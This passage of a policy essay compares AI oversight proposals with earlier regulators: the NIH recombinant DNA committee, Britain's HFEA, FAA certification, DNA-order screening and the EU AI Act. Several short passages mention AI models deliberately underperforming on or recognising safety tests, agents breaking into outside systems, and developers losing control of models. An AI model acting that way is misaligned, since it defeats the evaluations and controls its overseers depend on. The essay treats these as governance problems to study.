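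Berg and his colleagues then convened the Asilomar meeting of February 1975. Almost everyone there worked in the life sciences, as Aidinoff and Kaiser note in *We've Been Here Before*. The participants recommended continuing the pause for the time being and proposed matching the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. NIH's new committee first met the day after Asilomar ended and spent more than a year turning the containment proposal into the Guidelines of June 1976.

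The Guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed careful practices, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks, filtered air and exit showers. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, allowed a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain in which no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

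The Guidelines set the minimum combination of physical and biological containment according to the source of the DNA. Random fragments of primate DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because they were the most likely to contain a virus that could infect people. Fragments from cold-blooded animals such as frogs usually required only P2 with EK2. The Guidelines banned some work, including cloning the genes for the most potent toxins and releasing engineered organisms into the environment. Nearly all of these rules were based on informed guesswork, since nobody had yet measured how dangerous the organisms were.

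### Who sat on the committee and how it changed a rule

The committee began as a small group of scientists, some of whom worked with recombinant DNA, and soon added a political scientist and an ethicist. In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, enlarged it to 25 members and reserved seats for people with backgrounds in fields such as law, public health and the environment. One of the new members was Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher who had helped write stricter local rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

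The committee voted on recommendations, but the director of NIH made the decisions. NIH was also the main funder of the research. This conflict of interest troubled critics because Congress had broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

At first the Guidelines were harder to change than their informal status suggests. The first full revision took two and a half years, with public hearings and an environmental assessment, but it included a quicker procedure for later changes. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal for comment at least 30 days before the committee debated it and voted in an open meeting. The director could then accept it after finding that it posed no significant risk to health or the environment. The committee met several times a year, so a well-supported change could take only months.

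The same procedure let the committee make exceptions to a ban. In 1983 it recommended letting Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, spray potato plants with bacteria they had altered to reduce frost damage, and the director agreed. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the trial because NIH had not properly assessed its effects on the environment. An appeals court upheld the order against this trial the following year. The committee had many molecular biologists but little expertise in ecology, and its recommendation did not replace the assessment that a general environmental statute required.

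### The bills of 1977 and the laboratories out of reach

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977. The main ones would have extended the Guidelines to private laboratories, which NIH's funding conditions did not cover. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission with a majority of members from outside science. Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave oversight with the health department.

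Both efforts failed. The sponsors disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter local rules, and scientists lobbied hard against a new commission. The evidence also increasingly supported the scientists. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA researchers put into it. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn.

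If Kennedy's bill had passed, a commission would have started work just as the reason for having one weakened, and Congress might have been slow to abolish it. But without a statute, the rules still did not apply to industry. NIH tried to cover companies through a voluntary scheme, under which they could submit their plans to the committee. Several did, including Eli Lilly, which wanted to grow insulin-producing bacteria in batches larger than the 10 litres the Guidelines normally allowed. Firms had reason to cooperate, because a scandal could have revived the bills, and a company that ignored the Guidelines would have been in a weak position if someone sued.

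Some cities did bind private laboratories. In Cambridge, home of Harvard and MIT, the mayor opened a hearing the same evening in June 1976 that federal officials announced the Guidelines. A citizens' review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how researchers explained their plans to people with no scientific training and faced a complete ban if the board could not agree on rules the city council would accept. The board accepted the research but called for a five-person biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond what NIH required. The council unanimously adopted the ordinance in February 1977, and as city law it applied regardless of who funded the research.

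### Loosening the rules

NIH scientists tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice in a P4 laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Results like this and the conclusions of the Falmouth meeting supported a series of relaxations. The revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered containment for many experiments and exempted others. A year later, most work with the standard strain could go ahead at P1. In 1981 two scientists, one of them a signatory of the 1974 letter, proposed making the Guidelines entirely voluntary. The committee refused, but it cut the requirements again in 1982 and handed more decisions to local biosafety committees.

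The committee later began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy, which puts new genes into patients. In 1990 it approved the first authorised treatment trial, for children with a severe immune deficiency. The FDA had legal power over the same trials, and researchers complained that they had to satisfy two bodies. In 1997 NIH ended the committee's role in approving individual trials but kept its public discussion of novel ones. That discussion drew fresh attention after a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in 1999. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of gene therapy altogether and replaced the committee with a panel that advises on emerging biotechnology in general, but the Guidelines remained in force.

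This is an unusually good record of revision. The regulator started with strict rules, paid for research into whether they were necessary, and relaxed them as results came in. But nearly every major change to the laboratory rules loosened them, as the regulated scientists wanted, so those scientists had a strong incentive to run the experiments and bring the results to the committee. The history is much less informative about whether such a board could quickly tighten its rules against the wishes of the people who supply its evidence, which a board for AI might have to do.

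### A licensing board under a fixed statute

Britain's embryo board has had statutory powers from the start. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority, and Parliament created the HFEA in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Anyone who creates, stores or studies human embryos outside the body needs an HFEA licence, whether the work is publicly or privately funded, and working without one is a crime.

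Under the Act, neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a doctor or someone involved in embryo research or fertility treatment. People from these groups must fill at least a third of the remaining seats but fewer than half. The health secretary appoints the members. Most of the authority's money comes from fees that clinics must pay.

The authority can decide individual cases and rewrite its code of practice for clinics. Some rules can change only through a new Act, and others, including those on mitochondrial donation, only through regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from the mother. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. To avoid passing them on, an embryologist moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and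 no nucleus. The child has DNA from three people, though only about 0.1 per cent comes from the donor.

The 1990 Act did not allow such an embryo to be placed in a woman. In 2008 Parliament kept this ban but allowed ministers to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. The HFEA convened an expert panel that reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time, the panel found no evidence that the technique was unsafe and asked for further experiments. Meanwhile the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, examined the ethics, and the HFEA ran a public consultation. The Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords by 280 to 48.

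Parliament had permitted the technique, but no clinic could use it yet. In its fourth report, in 2016, the panel warned that a few faulty mitochondria travel with the transferred material and might multiply. It recommended cautious use, only for women who were unlikely to have a healthy child by having their own embryos tested. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. It also has to approve each patient, and it approved the first two in 2018. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight babies, including one set of identical twins. All eight were developing normally. The team detected no faulty mitochondrial DNA in the blood of most of the babies at birth. The highest level in the others was 16 per cent, and disease usually appears only at much higher levels.

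The HFEA has no comparable discretion over the 14-day limit. The Act bans keeping an embryo in the laboratory past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, the first visible sign of the future body's axis, whichever comes first. Warnock's committee wanted a definite line that the public could trust, and it had a biological reason to draw the line at the streak, because an embryo can rarely split into twins afterwards. For years the limit did not restrict researchers because they could not keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams, one in Cambridge and one in New York, grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day rule. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket objection to going further. By the end of 2024 the HFEA favoured a limit of 28 days. It can recommend this change to ministers but cannot license experiments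 past day 14.

The limit was part of a political bargain, not a safety measure. It gave opponents of embryo research, and people who were merely uneasy about it, a boundary that scientists could not later persuade a committee to remove. Researchers who want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin, object that the limit blocks their work without improving safety. But the HFEA's freedom to decide other cases may depend on that bargain, because Parliament was more willing to trust a board with licences once it had settled the most contentious question itself.

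The fixed part has the same kind of gap as the plant rules. Scientists can now assemble stem cells into structures that closely resemble early embryos without using an egg or sperm. The Act probably does not cover these structures, so British researchers wrote a voluntary code in 2024.

### What a clean record can prove

In the half century since Asilomar, nobody has traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism from a laboratory. The record would be the same whether the Guidelines worked, as supporters of expert boards often argue, or the organisms were nearly harmless all along.

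Two pieces of evidence favour the second explanation. When the rules were relaxed, laboratories moved large amounts of work from strict containment to ordinary benches, and no outbreak followed. Laboratories also leaked natural pathogens in the same period. In 1978 smallpox almost certainly escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked upstairs. If containment was that fallible, the good record with recombinant DNA probably owes more to the weakness of the bacteria than to containment. This does not show that the most dangerous work, which stayed at P4 or under a ban, would have been safe under weaker containment.

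Small harms could also have gone unnoticed. In the 1980s several researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris developed cancers, and investigators never established whether their laboratory work was the cause.

An accident-free record also puts only an upper limit on the accident rate. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, that limit is roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. A thousand experiments without an accident are therefore compatible with a true rate of three in a thousand. That rate would be reassuring if an accident meant a sick technician, but not if it could start a pandemic.

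For mitochondrial donation the numbers are much smaller. Even if all eight children stay well, the data could not exclude a serious complication in up to 31 per cent of births. The HFEA can reasonably accept that uncertainty because each patient already faces a high risk of having a sick child, the clinic treats few people, and doctors follow the children as they grow up. An error would not spread beyond the family it harmed, and the authority can stop approving patients while the total is still small. A board could not learn from the first few cases in this way if a developer released a model to hundreds of millions of people in a week.

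The boards were arguably more successful by other measures. Research continued in both countries, and the rules changed when the evidence changed. In Britain, a technique that many people found disturbing reached patients with Parliament's explicit consent.

### Who chose the question

The organisers of Asilomar have also been criticised for deciding not to discuss biological weapons or the genetic engineering of human beings. The historian Susan Wright argues that scientists thereby reduced a broad social question to a technical one about containment, which they were best placed to answer. Once the question was whether bacteria could escape, citizens' questions about who would own the technology, or whether anyone should alter human embryos, seemed irrelevant.

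The organisers had practical reasons to keep the agenda narrow. They had less than four days, and a meeting on every possible use of genetic engineering would probably have agreed on nothing. Containment was also the urgent problem, because the experiments were about to start. But the focus stayed narrow after the urgency had passed. The Guidelines dealt almost entirely with biosafety for their first several years, and the committee took up human gene therapy only in the 1980s, after religious leaders and a presidential commission had pressed the issue.

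The Cambridge hearings are the best evidence that scientists did not need to exclude the public. The citizens' board mastered the technical material, allowed the research and added safeguards. Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology, and Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the public process with building the trust that made this possible. Aidinoff and Kaiser may overstate the effect of the process, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but it clearly did not drive the industry away. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of the same essay, treats the scientists' self-policing as a small part of a larger negotiation. That account fits the record better than the popular story that Asilomar solved the problem.

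Lay members do not remove the problem of framing either. Before the 2015 vote, the British government adopted a working definition of genetic modification that covered only DNA in the cell nucleus. Ministers could then say that mitochondrial donation was not genetic modification, although it makes a change that daughters can pass on to their children. Critics objected that the definition settled part of the argument in advance. But they did so publicly before Parliament voted, whereas nobody outside science had a vote at Asilomar.

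### The EU's panel of AI scientists

The closest existing counterpart for AI is the scientific panel created by Article 68 of the EU AI Act. It may have up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms. Under the nationality rules listed in Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least one member must come from each country in the EU and the associated European trading area, no country may have more than three, and at least 80 per cent of members must come from that region. The Commission filled all 60 seats on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

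According to the European Commission, members serve in a personal capacity and most work at universities. The others come from bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. CorCom's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The Act requires members to be independent of AI developers. This is hard to achieve because an outside group such as Apollo usually needs a developer's permission to study an unreleased model. Excluding people from such groups would make the panel look more independent but leave it less knowledgeable.

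The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the Commission's AI Office. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model should be classed as having systemic risk even though it was trained with less computing power than the threshold. The Commission may then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The panel has none of these powers itself and must ask the Commission to request any information it needs from a developer.

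The NIH committee was also advisory, but the director had to seek its advice before making a major change to the Guidelines. The European Commission, by contrast, can act on a model without waiting for its panel, and can decline to act on an alert. The EU panel still has one important advantage, because the Commission, unlike NIH, can use its powers against any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe.

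The NIH committee published proposals in advance and argued about them in open meetings, while EU panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality. Confidentiality is reasonable because a detailed account of how to misuse a model could help someone do it, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the Commission is ignoring good advice. The panel also has no lay members. Companies and civil society sit on a separate Advisory Forum, so the people who might ask a different question don't take part when the scientists discuss an alert.

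The panel can at least meet when events require it. On 9 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems that summer, it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission. It held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

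### An industry-funded board for the United States

The United States has no comparable panel. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body after months of briefing the Trump administration and rival developers. The plan became public weeks after the government abruptly placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Hassabis called the move "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

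In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggests a standards body that would set benchmarks, or standardised tests of ability, and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. It would update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and eventually write some that developers could not see in advance. Once the process had been shown to work, models would have to pass before release in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

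This design is more adaptable than a computing threshold in a statute, because the benchmarks measure ability directly and the body could replace them without legislation. It could be hard to keep the results reliable, though. A developer wanting to avoid the frontier label could train a model to do poorly on the tests, and some models can already recognise when they are being tested. Hassabis expects the label to be prestigious, which is plausible while the testing is voluntary and light, but it may be less attractive once a failed test can block a product.

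In his essay, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to use. In the interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority, alongside members from industry and government. An independent majority matters because most of the board's funding would come from the companies under review. Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. It is also funded by industry, but its public governors outnumber those from industry. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves towards the industry's view. It proposes using neutral funding to write the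 standards and limiting industry money to shared testing equipment.

The same analysis compares the plan with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and gave high ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. The HFEA's example suggests that industry money is only part of that problem. Fertility clinics also fund their regulator, but the law sets the terms, and a clinic cannot choose a more lenient regulator the way a bond issuer could choose another agency. During the voluntary stage of the Hassabis plan, a developer that disliked the testing could stop submitting models, so the body would depend most on the companies' goodwill while it was building its reputation.

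Developers mostly welcomed the proposal. Within a day the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI had endorsed it, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point, TechCentral reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the aim but wanted a federal agency like the FAA, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubted the voluntary stage, saying that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard."

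NIH's experience mostly supports Wheeler. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, so nearly all of them resemble the companies that the Guidelines could not bind. Some of those companies complied voluntarily, but they faced the threat of legislation, and following the rules was only a small burden once they had been relaxed. An AI developer that delays a release by a month, however, may lose customers to a faster rival.

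The plan then lost its link to government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House considered a version in July, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By then Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with other developers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, Stan relayed a report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would write standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies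 had not said how it would enforce these standards.

They still described FINRA as the model, but FINRA's authority comes from the government. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses its business. The planned AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor a public agency overseeing it, so it would be weaker than FINRA even with excellent experts and a majority-independent board.

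The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September does not supply the missing authority, because it is voluntary and relies on each company's own board and an auditor the company hires. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire those auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent committee of each board to carry out a first review by 31 January 2027. Hassabis has continued to argue for something more formal. In October he called for certification that is proportionate to the risk and "can quickly change depending on where the technology goes", according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026).

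## Technical standards and accepted means of compliance

An agency or industry body that certifies products needs a test for them to pass, but a test written for last year's products may miss faults in this year's. Aviation regulators deal with this by separating the result a design must achieve from the method of proving that it does. The required result is in a regulation and rarely changes. The method, called a means of compliance, may come from FAA guidance, an industry standard or the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can use it once the FAA accepts it.

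### Rules for a single design

The FAA issued special conditions for the 787's computer network and lithium-ion batteries under section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), which covers novel designs that existing regulations do not adequately address. Such conditions must make the product as safe as the regulations would make a conventional one.

The FAA's battery rules for airliners dated from 1965, with paragraphs added in the late 1970s after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007), lithium-ion batteries were more likely than older types to overheat when overcharged, and some contained a flammable liquid. The agency published draft conditions in April 2007, received comments from one pilots' union, and issued the nine requirements unchanged that September. One required the design to prevent any self-sustaining, uncontrolled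 rise in temperature or pressure, a failure known as thermal runaway. The union wanted the crew to have a way of putting out a battery fire, but the FAA replied that its conditions were meant to prevent such fires.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 that was parked in Boston and had flown only 169 hours. Nine days later another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and regulators grounded the whole fleet for almost four months, as the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014) reports. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours.

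The requirement was sound, since a battery that met it would not have burned, but the means of compliance was not. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) traces the mistake to November 2006, when the battery's manufacturer drove a steel nail into one cell to cause a short circuit. That cell gave off smoke, but its neighbours did not fail. Boeing concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread, and in January 2007 the FAA approved a certification plan that did not test for it. The agency published the draft conditions three months later, so it had accepted the main tests before the union could comment on the requirement.

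The nail test had left out some of the conditions on a real aircraft. The battery was not electrically grounded, and it was at the temperature of a typical flight, well below its permitted maximum of 70°C. When the NTSB tested an ungrounded battery at 70°C in 2014, the failure spread to every cell. In a second test, with a grounded battery at normal temperature, the failure did not spread, but electrical arcing welded the damaged cell to the battery case. Researchers working on electric cars for the Department of Energy had known since about 2000 that a short circuit inside one cell could set off others. The NTSB suggested that the FAA consult a panel of independent experts whenever a manufacturer introduces new technology. FlightGlobal quoted the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was both Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the deficiency.

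In 2008 a committee that included Boeing and the battery manufacturer published an industry standard with tests for lithium-ion batteries in aircraft, and the FAA accepted the tests as a means of compliance. They did not fill the gap either, because they did not cover everything about how an installed battery behaves. Special conditions let the FAA set a requirement for a new technology years before passengers flew with it, but the agency still relied mainly on Boeing to decide how to test the battery.

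### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's one-in-a-billion figure for an "extremely improbable" failure comes from a short calculation. Historically, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore set a limit of one system-related accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the next step, which is to assume that a large aircraft has 100 separate failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident:

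10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption, and nobody had counted the failure conditions on a particular aircraft.

No manufacturer can test for such a low rate. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, it would need three billion flight hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the target. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years. Manufacturers therefore estimate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. They list the ways each system could fail, classify the effects from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and work out which combinations of faults would produce the worst effects. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a billion.

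This calculation assumes that the three hydraulic systems fail independently. If one hydraulic failure in every thousand has a cause that also disables the other two systems, the chance of losing all three is about one in a million, a thousand times the target. In 1989 part of the tail engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the damage drained all three hydraulic systems. The pilots used the remaining engines to steer to Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing and more than 100 people died.

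The FAA's guidance uses the results of multiplying failure probabilities only to supplement engineering judgment. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024) counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also tells designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the result would not be catastrophic. The numbers are still useful because the manufacturer has to write down its assumptions, and others can check them against experience. Battery failures on the 787 disproved Boeing's estimate within 15 months of the aircraft's first passenger flight. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that AI laws have no comparable number for anyone to check.

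### Judging software by how it was written

Failure rates do not work well for software, which never wears out. A programming error is present from the first day and causes trouble whenever certain inputs occur. Regulators therefore ask for evidence that the developer worked in a way likely to find and remove errors, an approach called development assurance.

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA, a private American standards organisation, published in 2011 with its European counterpart. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect an error could have. At level A, where an error could be catastrophic, the developer must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D and none at level E. The developer must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Level A also requires especially thorough testing.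 If a program acts when "the aircraft is on the ground and the lever is up", the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

An FAA advisory circular names DO-178C as an acceptable method, but the FAA's regulations do not require it, so RTCA can revise the standard and the FAA can accept the new version without amending a regulation. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178C. That claim does not cover crashes in which the software worked as specified, as it did on the 737 MAX when it pushed the nose down after receiving false data from a sensor. The specification was at fault, and DO-178C mostly covers whether the code matches the specification.

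In practice, these documents change slowly. RTCA took 19 years to replace the previous version of DO-178. The FAA did not replace its June 1988 guidance on system safety until August 2024, although an advisory group had warned in 1998 that older methods of analysis might not be adequate for complex, software-based systems. For much of that time, engineers worked from an unofficial draft.

### Rewriting the small-aircraft rules

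The FAA's most ambitious use of this approach is the rewrite of Part 23, its regulation for aeroplanes that weigh up to 19,000 pounds and carry up to 19 passengers. Two FAA-sponsored studies had found that the old rules were based on outdated technology and were slow to accommodate equipment that could improve safety. In 2013 Congress ordered the FAA to replace them by December 2015. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) did so a year late and took effect in August 2017.

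The new Part 23 states the required results and leaves out most of the instructions for achieving them. For example, the FAA merged 32 detailed regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one that essentially requires markings to be easy to see and to make each instrument's function clear. A manufacturer may propose its own means of compliance, use standards from ASTM International, or follow the old, detailed regulations. A committee of manufacturers, regulators and other experts writes and updates the ASTM standards.

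The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the change three years later. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020) found that delays had shifted to the FAA's review of means of compliance. The FAA accepted its first set of ASTM standards in 2018 and then neither accepted nor rejected any more until September 2020, while ASTM issued four updates. One reason was that the FAA had assigned other work to the employee who coordinated these reviews. Budget limits also kept some FAA specialists away from the meetings where ASTM wrote the standards. One manufacturer waited two years for approval of its own method.

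Even the standards the FAA had accepted were hard to use, because no document showed which of them satisfied which regulation. Staff at one FAA office said an applicant had produced ten times as much paperwork as under the old rules. Some reviewers checked designs against the old text anyway, in case the new wording had led them to miss something. Others worried that firms that modify or repair aircraft might not be able to tell how the original design complies, since the regulation no longer shows this and the manufacturer's method may be a trade secret. By July 2020 the FAA had approved 11 modifications under the new rules but no complete new aircraft.

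Nobody knew whether the change had made flying safer or cheaper, either. FAA officials told GAO that they had no performance measures specific to the new rules and that nobody had directed them to develop any. GAO made seven recommendations, and the FAA has since carried out all of them. In 2022 the FAA accepted a table linking the regulations to the standards and published a guide for reviewers. The last recommendation covered how staff should record their concerns about a design, and GAO did not receive the documentation that settled it until April 2026.

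The FAA also began to collect data. According to GAO, the FAA reported in March 2025 that approval times had fallen and that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aircraft under the new rules. It also said that too few of these aircraft were flying to show a safety trend, and that this would probably remain true for quite some time.

The first two results are encouraging but weak. Approval times may have fallen only from the high level of the early years, when staff were learning the system, and GAO's summary does not compare them with times under the old rules. The new wording almost guarantees the absence of special conditions, because a regulation that prescribes no particular design will rarely fail to fit a new one. The count also excludes the most unusual new aircraft. In 2022 the FAA decided to certify electric air taxis that take off vertically as a special class,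 and it has published separate criteria for individual models. Nearly ten years after the rule took effect, the evidence indicates that the FAA can operate a performance-based system, but it is still unknown whether the system improves safety.

### Screening DNA orders

In biotechnology, the closest parallel is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA from a sequence a customer sends, which could let someone assemble a dangerous virus without having a sample. In 2017 Canadian researchers disclosed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had bought by mail. To screen an order, a company can compare it with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for placing it.

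In voluntary guidance issued in 2010, the US health department asked companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for matches to dangerous pathogens in stretches of 200 base pairs, the paired letters of the DNA sequence. Many large companies already screened orders under an agreement of their own. But screening costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. A customer can also evade screening by ordering short pieces and joining them. In a 2023 test conducted with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA.

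In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework with more force. Like the NIH Guidelines, it worked through research funding. From 26 April 2025, federally funded scientists were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. Its technical requirements were scheduled to tighten in October 2026, when suppliers would have to check sequences as short as 50 letters, down from 200, and screening would extend beyond officially listed pathogens and toxins to other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

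On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to start, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order was stricter in some ways, calling for screening that others could verify, enforcement through the terms of research grants, and a review at least every four years. The deadline passed in August 2025, and there was still no new framework at the start of 2026. This left US suppliers with voluntary guidance and researchers with no working purchasing rule. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to make screening a legal duty for suppliers, whoever their customers were.

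Technical work on DNA screening moved faster than regulation. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise the DNA that coded for them. Before publishing, they had privately told the software's developers and helped them write a fix. The improved programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins that were most likely to work. American DNA suppliers therefore had better screening methods available, but no binding rule required them to use any, whereas in aviation a binding rule has stayed in place while engineers changed the methods used to comply with it.

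### The EU's code and its missing standards

The EU has a binding rule for AI but has had difficulty supplying methods for complying with it. For general-purpose models, the detail is in the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the AI Act's duties in another adequate way. The code is thus very close to an accepted means of compliance in aviation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

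The safety chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk, the class that starts with the computing threshold discussed earlier. A developer must write a safety framework and, before releasing a model, assess at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. It must define levels of risk for each in advance, say which it considers acceptable, and explain to the Commission's AI Office why the model's risks fall within the acceptable levels.

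The Commission can question that explanation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. Even so, developers have more freedom under the code than aircraft manufacturers have under the FAA's rules. Boeing could propose its own battery test, but it could not decide how often a battery fire would be acceptable. The code leaves much of the decision about how much risk is acceptable to the developer, at least initially.

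The EU planned to use harmonised standards for "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's official journal, a product that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten topics by April 2025, but the committee writing them missed the deadline. No draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when the committee released one on quality management, less than a year before the duties were due to apply.

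Legislators then postponed the duties. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have started. It moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The AI Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but legislators chose to give those bodies more time.

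The delay was reasonable for the companies involved, because a duty to make a system suitably accurate and robust is hard to meet until someone specifies how accurate is enough and how to measure it. The FAA had the same problem when its acceptance of ASTM standards stalled, but manufacturers could still use the old Part 23 as a means of compliance. The EU had no older AI rules to fall back on. Any legislature that sets broad performance goals for a new technology will depend on standards writers, and it cannot make them finish on time.

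### Standards that developers write for themselves

Leading developers had written standards before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Each describes capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give substantial help in building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would then need. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on biosafety levels, which descend from the containment levels of the 1970s. It also promised in its policy to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards in place.

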